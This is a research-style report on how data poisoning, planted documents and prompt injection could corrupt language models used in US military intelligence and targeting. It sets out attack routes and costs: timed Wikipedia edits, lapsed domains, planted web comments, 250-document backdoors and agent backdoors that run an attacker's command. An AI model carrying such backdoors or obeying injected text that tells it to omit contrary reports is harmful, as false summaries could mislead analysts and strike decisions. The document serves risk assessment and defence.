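# Data poisoning and planted documents in military language-model intelligence

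## How language models are used in military intelligence, and where outside text reaches them

Intelligence services collect far more text and imagery than their analysts can review, and the US military now uses large language models for part of the reading. These programs, the kind behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, write by predicting text one fragment of a word at a time. Soldiers and analysts use them to search archives, summarize reports and draft assessments, some of which inform decisions about what to bomb.

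An enemy who knows that military analysts use language models has a reason to feed those models misleading text. He can put false text on the public web in the hope that a company trains a model on it, which is data poisoning. He can also plant a forged or misleading document where a model will find it and relay it to an analyst. Whether either method could lead to a wrongful strike depends on what text the model was trained on, what it reads when in use, who checks its output and how long they have to do so.

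### What a model reads before it answers

A developer builds a model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model processes a very large corpus, mostly web pages, and predicts each next fragment of text. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the correct fragment slightly more likely. The software doesn't check whether the text is true, so a claim repeated on enough pages becomes easy to predict, whoever wrote them. ExecutiveGov, a trade site for US government contractors, points out in an article on poisoning that commercial models such as ChatGPT and Claude learn partly from publicly available text. The Pentagon is buying these models.

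Next, in post-training, the developer uses far less text, chosen more carefully (sample answers, ratings of good and bad replies), to turn the raw predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. The weights then stay fixed until the developer trains again, so the model contains no information about yesterday's troop movements, which is a serious defect in an intelligence tool.

The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages that seem to match the user's question and gives them to the model along with the question. The model receives the operator's standing instructions, the earlier conversation, the question and the retrieved passages as one stream of text, and writes its answer from all of it. Markers show which parts are instructions and which are material to report on, but the model follows this distinction only because training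 made it likely to, and sometimes it doesn't.

How easily an outsider can plant text depends largely on which collection the software searches. In June 2026 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2026), announced that it was moving the search functions of GAMECHANGER, its tool for finding policy documents, into GenAI.mil, the department's general chatbot portal. An outsider would have difficulty planting a page in the Pentagon's own policy library. But Gemini, on the same portal, grounds its answers in cached Google search results, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. Some service members have complained that this default could corrupt the data, a reasonable concern because anyone can publish a web page.

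### From collection to strike

The best-documented military system that uses language models is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 as a narrow experiment in searching drone footage, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, the data-analysis company Palantir now integrates the platform, which merges sensor and intelligence feeds into one interface where users identify targets, weigh responses and track outcomes. No full diagram of how text moves through Maven is public, so any account of the sequence has to combine press reports with ordinary targeting practice.

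Intelligence work starts with collecting satellite images, drone video, intercepted messages, reports from human sources, and open-source intelligence (OSINT), meaning news, social media, shipping records and other public material. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* explains that militaries combine these sources because the software generally works better with more data. As a warning, it cites a Chinese merchant ship that US forces nearly boarded after an AI system misled analysts about its cargo. UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*, citing Defense News, reports that defense officials put Maven's intake at about 6 million pages of text a day. Reading that much at two minutes a page would take 25,000 people an eight-hour day.

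When an analyst asks about a site, a unit or a person, the software retrieves the files that seem relevant and the model summarises them. A source with direct knowledge of Claude's military capabilities told CBS News, for *How the military is using AI in war*, that Claude's main task was to sift through large amounts of intelligence reports, find patterns and summarise them. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* relays an account from people who spoke to the BBC, who said that analysts review satellite and drone imagery in Maven and that the data then go to Claude and other language models, which help to identify potential targets.

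The same people said the software then helped analysts prepare one-page reports for their superiors. A page has little room, so a claim that rests on one doubtful document can easily reach a superior without that document.

The next step is target nomination, in which someone formally proposes a place or person for attack, with a location and a reason. Accounts differ on how much of this the model does. The CBS News source said the targeting process remains human-driven. According to Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of reporting by the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, Claude generated target recommendations with precise coordinates inside Maven and ranked them. Both accounts can be true if a person approves a list that the model drafted.

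A commander then approves or refuses the strike. Maven helps at this stage too. In a demonstration described by Newsmax, a Pentagon official showed the software turning an observed threat into a targeting workflow and presenting a commander with options. Retired Admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News in March 2026 that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day, and that the turnaround for the next strike could be under four hours. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports a claim by Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, that planning a day of 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Money.bg reports a reduction from 2,000 analysts to about 20. These figures don't agree, and Sankar is selling the product, but they all point to fewer people with less time to notice a bad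 claim.

An adversary can get text into this sequence at two points. The first is the training data, before the military receives the model. At that stage, the adversary doesn't know which pages the developer will keep, which model the Pentagon will buy or what an analyst will ask, and may wait many months for any effect. But if the attempt succeeds, it affects every copy of the model. The second point is the set of documents that the model reads during use. An adversary can aim a document at a particular place and week, but the document has to survive collection and retrieval first, and it stays in the file as evidence.

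Outside text can reach a language model on a classified network through both its training data and the documents it analyzes. The model that a company installs there has already been trained on text from the public web. Much of what an intelligence service collects was written by the enemy, including intercepted messages, captured files and social media posts. These documents can be false even when classification restricts who can read them.

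### Four causes of one false sentence

Suppose a model writes in a summary that a warehouse holds missile parts, when it actually holds grain. Four different faults could cause this error.

| Cause | What happened | What a checker would find |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone seeded the web with the claim and the model absorbed it in training | The claim comes back even with every document removed |
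| Planted document | Someone forged a report on the warehouse and the model summarised it faithfully | The claim disappears when the checker removes the forged file |
| Indirect prompt injection | A file held text that the model took as an order, for instance to leave out contrary reports | The summary changes when the checker removes the file, and the file holds wording aimed at a model |
| The model's own error | The model confused two warehouses or made up the detail | No file supports the claim, and a second run may well give another answer |

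Poisoning can plant a backdoor, which has no effect until a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase, appears in the input. Another form, belief manipulation, needs no trigger and slants the model's answers whenever the targeted subject comes up.

Poisoning and plain error look much alike to an analyst, because in both cases the model's output contains a claim that none of the documents it was given supports. Asking a different model is a weaker test than it seems. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an official Pentagon News article by Lopez, presents the several models on GenAI.mil as a chance to get "a first, second and third opinion". But their makers all draw on the public web, and their training data probably overlap a good deal. If three models were trained on the same false pages, they would agree with each other.

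When an analyst asks a model to summarise a planted document, even a perfectly accurate summary will repeat the document's false claims. Better models therefore don't fix this problem unless they also get better at assessing whether their sources are reliable.

Some false outputs come from records that were once correct but are now out of date. A US missile probably hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. Money.bg reports that people familiar with the preliminary findings blamed outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency, although public satellite images show that the school had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017. If that account is right, nobody forged the data. Anyone investigating a mistaken strike has to rule out outdated data before looking for enemy tampering.

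### Support for a decision, and weapons that decide

Maven is a decision-support system, which means it sorts information and proposes options, including targets, while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Public reporting on language models in the Iran war describes decision support. According to CBS News, language models are not flying the planes or firing the missiles, though people use them for much of the analysis beforehand. Anthropic's terms for government users required humans to make any decision on a military target.

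Aaron McLean, a CBS News analyst, said of Israel's missile defences that no human team can decide in real time which of several hundred incoming drones and missiles to intercept, and that AI does this instead. He did not describe a language model reading documents, so planted text has no obvious way into the system.

The documented uses of language models for decision support are searching, sifting and summarising reports, preparing short papers for superiors, and helping to identify and rank potential targets. The evidence is firmest for summarising. The evidence for ranked targets with coordinates comes from newspaper investigations with unnamed sources. The word "formally" matters in the definition of decision support, because a person who approves a target after reading one machine-written page has made the decision, even though most of what he knows about the target came from the model.

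### What the United States has deployed

GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with a single model, Google's Gemini, as Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) recounts. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil, from OpenAI, and Grok for Government, from Elon Musk's merged SpaceX and xAI. All three hold accreditation at Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's standard for sensitive material below the level of classification. The portal had by then taken on more than 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million personnel, according to the US Department of War's *Department of War Launches Starshield AI's Grok for Government on GenAI.mil*. (The Trump administration uses that name for the Defense Department, though only Congress can change it in law.)

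Officials from the Pentagon and OpenAI told Nextgov that they don't want to use the models on the GenAI.mil portal for combat, which still leaves many other military uses. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the portal to write a complete exercise operations order for Southern Command's area in six weeks with nine writers, where a much larger staff would normally need six to nine months, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). OpenAI also said that it does not train its public models on data from the portal. This protects secrets from leaking through those models, but it does not keep false text out of the portal.

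Outside text reaches these models through search features such as Gemini's cached search results. ChatGPT Mil also has an "Offline Search" function that gives detailed citations and that staff can refresh as new information appears, a person familiar with the work told DefenseScoop (*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The citations at least let a careful reader check the original page.

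A live feed from X, the social network that Musk owns, would give adversaries the most direct way to get text to military readers. In December 2025 the US Department of War promised Grok users "real‑time global insights from the X platform" in *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. xAI repeated the promise in *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025), along with a plan to supply models for classified operational work. When Grok launched the following August, the department's announcement listed reasoning modes, workspaces and reusable playbooks but didn't mention X. Officials may have dropped the feed, postponed it or left it out of the announcement, so the link between Grok and X remains promised but unconfirmed.

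The Pentagon has separate agreements for AI on classified networks, which it announced on 1 May 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026). The companies are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, for information up to secret, and Impact Level 7, for highly restricted data (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026). The official text, the US Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*, does not list the models or installation dates. GenAI.mil may also move to higher classification levels. Cameron Stanley, who heads the digital and AI office, said in the summer that he was looking at this, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*.

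In March 2026 CBS News called Claude the only large-scale AI system so far operational on the Pentagon's classified systems. By then the Pentagon had ordered its removal, in a dispute over Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month deadline on 27 February, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. The deadline slipped, and on 5 October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". Several people familiar with the matter said that staff had still used Claude the week before, for intelligence analysis and for operations against Iran. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, MyJoyOnline's reprint of the BBC's report, includes both statements. Palantir's Shyam Sankar then said in a television interview that the Pentagon had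 already replaced Claude, with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which anyone can download and run. Each replacement has its own training data, so a judgement about how exposed Claude was to poisoning does not carry over to Maven as it stands now.

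Maven's scale is easier to establish than the language model's contribution to it. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the platform's help in the first 24 hours of the war, and 13,000 by the one-month mark. But Maven also handles imagery, maps and the pairing of weapons with targets, so a strike could pass through it without any contribution from a language model. Maven's use is also spreading. The Marine Corps has opened the system to all its commands, UA.News reports, and NATO acquired it in March 2025, according to Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026).

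### The plan to train on classified data

So far, models on classified networks have processed secret documents but have not been trained on them. The Pentagon has been discussing letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. MIT Technology Review reported this, citing a US defense official, and The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* relays the details. A copy of a model would be trained on the classified material in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with clearance. Officials want to test the idea first on unclassified data such as commercial satellite imagery.

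Training a model on real surveillance reports should help it handle new ones, and curated military records are harder for outsiders to tamper with than the open web. Hegseth had already promised in January to open up operational data from two decades of military and intelligence work, according to BGR's *The Pentagon Is Integrating Elon Musk's Grok AI Days After Huge Controversy*.

The plan would also connect the two entry points, retrieval and training. Today a forged document in a classified archive does harm only when the software retrieves it, and an analyst who discovers the forgery can delete it. Once a company has trained a model on that archive, the forgery may have altered the model's weights, and deleting the file would not undo the change. Intelligence archives contain a good deal of undetected enemy deception.

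### What the Pentagon has not confirmed

The department has said little on the record. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command, told Bloomberg that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster", according to NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*. Officials supplied the figure of 6 million pages a day and said that Maven helped to identify and strike more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours. The October statement about Anthropic confirms that the department had been using the company's products.

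CBS News noted in March that the Pentagon has not said exactly how it deploys AI tools in the war. The Pentagon and Palantir both declined to comment to Newsmax on how Maven had performed. The list of models that replaced Claude comes from a contractor. International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026) reports that Iran accused the United States in November of using Maven and Claude against it, but Iran is a party to the war, so its accusation is not independent evidence of what either system did.

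No one has established what part AI played at Minab. CBS News could not verify whether Claude had any role. Bloomberg reported that Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven's AI. According to Clubic, Sankar calls that inaccurate and thinks human error is likely, but he defers to a final report and doesn't know when it will come out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know whether Claude had been involved.

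The Pentagon has not published which outside sources feed the language models inside Maven, or whether a summary records the documents behind each claim. For poisoning and planted documents, this is the most important gap in the public record.

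## Estimating the risk from poisoned training data

To judge how exposed a model is to data poisoning, an assessor must estimate how likely planted text is to reach the training corpus and how much it would change the finished model if it did. Researchers have mostly measured these separately and with different kinds of poison, so multiplying their results without checking that they are comparable can produce a number that no experiment supports.

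An enemy who wants a future model to misidentify a grain warehouse as a missile store must get his text past the developer's data-cleaning software. The text must then affect the model's weights during pretraining, and some of that effect must last through post-training. The attempt can fail at any of these steps, and the enemy usually won't find out which one.

### Lapsed web addresses and timed Wikipedia edits

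Most early papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could do so.

One poisoning attack works on datasets that are only lists of web addresses. The publisher doesn't store the content, so each user downloads it from the original sites, sometimes years later. By then some domain names have lapsed, and anyone can buy one and serve different content from the old address. The datasets studied held images paired with captions or names. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each contain several hundred million images. Carlini and colleagues bought some lapsed domains and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though their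 server returned only an error message.

The other way uses Wikipedia, and this one matters more for language models because Wikipedia is text. Wikipedia bars crawlers from its live site, so training corpora draw on its official snapshots. It takes these twice a month, copying the articles in a predictable order. An attacker who edits an article just before it is copied gets the false version into that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer corrects the live page within minutes, as volunteers usually do. Carlini and colleagues could predict when most articles would be copied to within about 30 minutes, and they found that roughly a third of corrections took more than an hour. From this they estimated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's documents. They made no edits, and they concede that bans and limits on rapid editing would probably keep a real attacker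 below that figure. Many smaller Wikipedias looked easier to poison. Across the other languages they studied, the median estimate was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

These figures are now mostly of historical interest. After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the maintainers of six of the image datasets added digital fingerprints that let users check whether a file has changed. Carlini and colleagues also told Wikipedia about the snapshot problem. They searched two datasets for signs of a real attack using lapsed domains and found none.

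Wikipedia's share of training data also varies a good deal. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) applied the 6.5% estimate to the training corpus for OLMo, an openly documented model. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of that corpus, so they estimated that an attacker could reach up to 0.27% of it through Wikipedia alone. In Dolma 3, a later corpus for the same family of models, Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of documents, according to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. The two shares aren't exactly comparable, because the second counts documents rather than text, but poisoning through Wikipedia probably matters less than it did.

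### What happens to a reader comment

Nearly all of a modern corpus comes from ordinary web pages, many of them by way of Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. Graf and colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker could get text into it through comment sections, where strangers can write on pages that they don't own. They call their method HalfLife, and it is a product of three probabilities:

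P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Each probability applies only to the cases that passed the step before.

For the first one, they scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4%. They replaced the real comments in the saved pages with their own (questions with answers, averaging 37.5 words), without posting anything on real sites. They then ran a standard program that strips out menus and other boilerplate. The planted comment remained in 71.9% of cases.

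They then put the extracted text through the filters that the makers of Dolma 3 had used. Rules about length, repetition and odd symbols passed 28.8% of the pages. A language filter passed 40.4% of the remainder, and a program that scores writing quality passed 47.1% of what was left. Together these come to 5.5%. The whole calculation is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

Out of 10,000 crawled pages, about 340 have comments, about 244 of the planted comments survive extraction, and about 13, or 0.13% of the pages crawled, reach the corpus. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, a difference too small to matter here. The filters did little to single out the planted text. Pages with planted comments passed at 5.5% and pages with their original comments at 7.2%, presumably because the software scores a page as a whole and the comment is a small part of it.

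The 0.13% is the chance for a page picked at random from the crawl. A real attacker would skip pages without comment sections, so his chance per posted comment would be about 4%. But the 3.4% includes every page that displays comments, and many of those sites require an account. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that 23% of pages with comments let people post without one. Moderators and spam blockers would also delete some comments before a crawler saved the page. The researchers couldn't see those protections in saved pages, so they say they may have overestimated the opportunity for attackers.

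All three numbers also come from one public pipeline. The companies that supply the Pentagon may crawl and filter quite differently, and an assessor who can get their figures should use those in the formula instead. For example, the Dolma 3 filter keeps only pages that look like English, so a comment in Persian on a Persian page would almost never pass, but a developer who wants a multilingual model would keep many such pages. Graf and colleagues expect that less common languages would be easier to saturate because there is less honest text to compete with.

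A government that runs its own news sites doesn't need comment sections to plant text, and pages from propaganda networks already appear in Common Crawl. For text on the enemy's site, the first term of the formula becomes the chance that a crawler visits the site, and the other two terms still apply.

Paid advertising fails as an alternative to comments, even though anyone can buy space on thousands of sites, because Common Crawl saves pages without running the scripts that load ads. A site that sells automated ad space leaves an empty slot in its page, and a script fills the slot when a reader's browser opens the page. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million ad slots on 330,567 saved pages.

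Graf and colleagues then reopened 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run scripts. Most of the slots filled, but three-quarters held their content in frames that browsers keep separate from the surrounding page, so the words never became part of the page's text. About 6% of the slots added text to the page, all of it Google's own topic links or stray code. This rules out automated ads as a source of poisoned text for these kinds of crawlers, but not sponsored articles, which were left out of the study and which a publisher prints like any other text.

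### A backdoor from 250 documents

The best-known study of whether poisoned data changes a model is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word fragments).

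The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus. Each document contained a piece of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred tokens of random gibberish. The researchers wanted to train the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They counted the attack as a success if perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict, rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

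The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The amount of clean text mattered surprisingly little. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, and the backdoor still worked even though the 250 documents made up just 0.00016% of the larger model's training tokens.

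At Graf's inclusion rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013) to get 250 documents into a corpus. If he posts only where he sees a comment section, he needs roughly 6,300 comments. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which allows for lower inclusion rates than their own, and they think automated software could post to that many.

This estimate is less reliable than it looks, even for the backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested. Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words is perhaps 50 tokens, and nobody has shown that 250 comments would be as effective as 250 long documents. The inclusion rate also comes from comments in fluent English, and gibberish would probably pass the quality filter less often. Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, and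 when Graf and colleagues tried this, the gibberish survived in only 1.2% of documents. The 190,000 figure therefore combines the survival rate of readable sentences with a document count from tests that used long passages of gibberish. It shows that the attack isn't absurd, but the real requirement is probably higher.

The figure doesn't apply to planting a false belief. A backdoor trigger can be a phrase that occurs nowhere else in the corpus, so no clean document contradicts what the model learns about it, and the model only has to learn to produce noise after the phrase. To plant a false claim about the warehouse, an attacker has to get the model to repeat it in answer to questions whose wording the attacker can't foresee, and the claim competes with any true text on the subject. Souly and colleagues describe their backdoors as a narrow subset and leave open whether more complex behaviour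 needs more poison.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) gives one indication of how much more. It studied models that researchers had deliberately trained to accept invented facts through fine-tuning, which is extra training on a model that has already finished pretraining. This typically required 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and more for implausible claims. At Graf's rate, that many documents would mean about 1.5 million to 7.5 million attempted pages, again if a comment could stand in for a whole document. Pretraining may well need more, because the false documents are more concentrated in fine-tuning.

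A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish has some military use. An enemy could put the trigger into files it expects to be captured, so that a model produces gibberish instead of a summary. But the analyst would see at once that something was wrong. A fluent but false sentence about a warehouse would not alert the analyst in this way, so the experiments on beliefs matter more for strike decisions.

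### Beliefs before and after post-training

Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of poison and, unlike Souly and colleagues, followed the models through post-training. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison, and then turned the models into chat assistants with clean data.

For the belief experiment, the researchers chose 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, such as which of two rivers is longer. The poisoned text consisted of dialogues in which an assistant always favoured the attacker's choice, which was always wrong for the factual comparisons. The researchers held back some questions for testing and checked whether the model gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative. After post-training, the poisoned models still tended to favour the attacker's choice on both products and facts.

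The gibberish backdoor survived post-training almost perfectly when the trigger was present, and it still worked when only 0.001% of the tokens were poison. A backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests did not measurably survive. Zhang and colleagues tested lower shares of poison only for the gibberish attack, so their evidence on beliefs comes entirely from the 0.1% rate. In a training set of 100 billion tokens, that rate amounts to 100 million tokens of poison, more than 200 times what Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor.

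Graf and colleagues tried smaller doses on smaller models. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on text that favoured one company over a rival: Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, Pfizer over Moderna. Their score is the percentage of held-out comparisons in which the model gives the attacker's answer a higher probability. A clean model scores a little over 50%. The table gives the shift from a clean model of the same size, in percentage points, before and after clean post-training.

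| Model size | 0.001% poison, before | 0.001% poison, after | 0.1% poison, before | 0.1% poison, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150M | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260M | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709M | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3B | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

At the 0.1% rate, post-training reduced the 1.3-billion-parameter model's shift from 19.0 points to 2.6. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%. A shift of 2.6 points corresponds to one or two answers out of 60 (20 held-out comparisons for each of three company pairs), so it is hard to be sure that any shift remained. When the researchers removed the question-and-answer labels and planted plain text, the 1.3-billion-parameter model finished 0.3 points below the clean one, which is no effect.

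This is the most reassuring result in the literature for anyone assessing a large model, but there are two reasons not to rely on it too heavily.

Graf and colleagues used only 40 short examples of poison in each experiment. At the 0.1% rate, the largest model read about 52 million tokens of poison, so it must have seen each example many thousands of times. A state with a language model would write thousands of different articles, and variety seems to matter. In *Believe It or Not*, using 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000, with the same amount of training, reduced belief in one implausible claim from 80% to 50%. A more varied campaign might therefore plant a more lasting belief than Graf and colleagues did.

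The other reason is that 2.6 points is an average over well-known companies. A model's training data includes a vast amount about Boeing but may include almost nothing about a particular warehouse. One would expect false text to have more effect in such a data void, where little reliable text contradicts it, but the evidence is thin and, if anything, points the other way. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued the pretraining of existing models on false statements and found larger shifts for concrete facts that come up often than for specialised or time-bound ones. However, its highest rates of false answers, up to about 64%, came when 90% or more of the statements were poisoned, a far larger share than in a web corpus.

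*Layer of Truth* also reports that beliefs tended to flip suddenly after long stretches without change. If this holds at realistic doses, a small effect in a small experiment is poor evidence that a somewhat larger dose would be harmless.

The lower poison rates are the relevant ones for an assessor. Graf's 0.13% is a share of documents, whereas the poison rates in the experiments on effect are shares of tokens. Suppose an attacker commented on every page in Common Crawl that accepts comments. If the average page has 1,000 tokens and each comment has 50, the comments that got through would make up about 0.0065% of the text. Reaching 0.1% of a trillion-token corpus would take a billion tokens, or 20 million comments that survive every filter. Comments alone won't reach that level, but a network of sites full of machine-written articles might get closer.

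### Whether the count or the share of poison matters

Frontier developers train on far more text than any of these experiments used. If an attacker must poison a fixed share of the corpus, the attack gets harder as the corpus grows, and a developer with a large enough corpus is fairly safe. If the attack needs only a fixed number of documents, a larger corpus gives no protection, and it includes more pages where the attacker could plant them.

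For simple backdoors, the evidence suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. Besides the 72 models, Souly and colleagues took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched about equally often, whatever the share. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning when they increased the clean data a hundredfold.

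The table from Graf and colleagues allows a rough check of whether the shift in a model's beliefs depends only on the share of poison in its training data. They trained each model on about 40 tokens of text per parameter, so the same share means more poison for a bigger model. At 0.001%, the smallest model got about 26,000 tokens of poison and the largest about 520,000, and the shift before post-training grew from 3.0 to 11.2 points. If only the share mattered, the shift should have stayed about the same.

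That comparison can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned tokens from that of model size, because both grew together. It helps to compare models trained on similar amounts of poison at different dilutions. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% trained on about 284,000 and shifted by 11.1, although its poison was ten times more dilute. In a second pair, the more dilute poison had less effect. The 150-million-parameter model at 0.01% trained on 600,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 16.0 points, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model at 0.001% trained on 520,000 and shifted by 11.2. So dilution may weaken a planted belief somewhat, but far less than in proportion.

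If the token count is what carries over, the figure to worry about is 520,000 tokens, which is roughly 10,000 comments, or nearly 8 million attempted pages at Graf's rate. A state could run a campaign that large. In this experiment, that many tokens produced a tilt of 11 points before post-training and 2.3 points after.

Two other 2026 papers complicate the picture. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, looked at general damage, with no particular behaviour as the target. They trained matched pairs of models, one clean and one with a share ε of corrupted text, and measured how much worse the poisoned model predicted clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, followed a power law,

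Δ ≈ C ε^a

where C and a are constants fitted to the measurements. If the damage depended smoothly on the share of poison, a would normally be 2, and halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The fitted exponents weren't whole numbers. In the theory that Halder and colleagues offer to explain this, rare examples carry much of what a model learns, and a comes out below 2, so diluting the poison helps less than one would hope. At comparable stages of training, larger models were more sensitive. For a vandal who wants to make a model worse overall, then, the share does seem to be the right measure, but an enemy with a particular warehouse in mind has little use for a slightly worse model.

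The other paper, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), found that adding clean data during fine-tuning can make poison stronger. Google's small Gemma model showed the planted behaviour 0% of the time after training on 15,000 poisoned examples alone, but 92% of the time in one run that mixed 2,500 poisoned examples with 97,500 clean ones. With only 500 poisoned examples, more clean data eventually weakened the poison. Nobody knows whether anything similar happens in pretraining, but a supplier who says that a small amount of poisoned data must be harmless is relying on an assumption that has failed in at least one setting.

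### A backdoor that acts

The most worrying recent result concerns agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poisoned pretraining data alone could make an agent run an attacker's command. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then put each model through several rounds of clean post-training to make it a working agent.

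One version of the backdoor used a rare string of characters as its trigger, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other used a kind of file path that would occur naturally on the target's machines, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything once the model is in use. With the file path, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, produced the harmful command for 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 10.5% with the rare string. The file path's rates for the two smaller agents were 51.9% and 13.1%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and they did as well on ordinary tasks as clean agents.

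Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries. This is reasonable for an agent that runs all day, but it gives a higher rate than a single try would. A rate of 92.7% over 32 tries is compatible with as little as 8% on a single try. The dose also matters. In a single training run using the rare string, the rate after post-training fell to 1.4% when they cut the poison to 2,500 documents.

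Poisoned documents that demonstrated the behaviour in a conversation worked badly. With the ordinary trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent reached just 3.2%. Documents that stated the rule as a fact, in many kinds of ordinary prose, gave the 92.7%. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches an agent how to respond without correcting what it has learned as fact. If they are right, an enemy who fills the web with varied, dull, factual-sounding text is using the method that is more durable and hardest for filters to catch.

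Hu and colleagues also found that larger models retained the planted command better through post-training, whereas Graf found that larger models lost more of the planted preference. The experiments differ in the trigger, the variety of the poison, the scoring and the post-training itself, so it isn't possible to say which difference is responsible. An assessor therefore can't assume that a bigger model is safer or more exposed without knowing what kind of poison is at issue. Hu and colleagues also planted a single fixed command. They leave open whether behaviour that a model must adapt to each situation, such as slanting an intelligence summary plausibly, would last as well.

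### What nobody has tested at frontier scale

None of these studies poisoned the pretraining of a frontier model. The largest models they trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, and Souly and colleagues did not put those through realistic post-training. The models used to test planted beliefs were smaller. Zhang's largest had 7 billion parameters and trained on about 5% of the text that a full OLMo run would use, and Graf's had 1.3 billion. The models now on Pentagon networks are probably far larger, although their makers don't publish the sizes. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable to their backdoor, but say they lacked the computing power to confirm it.

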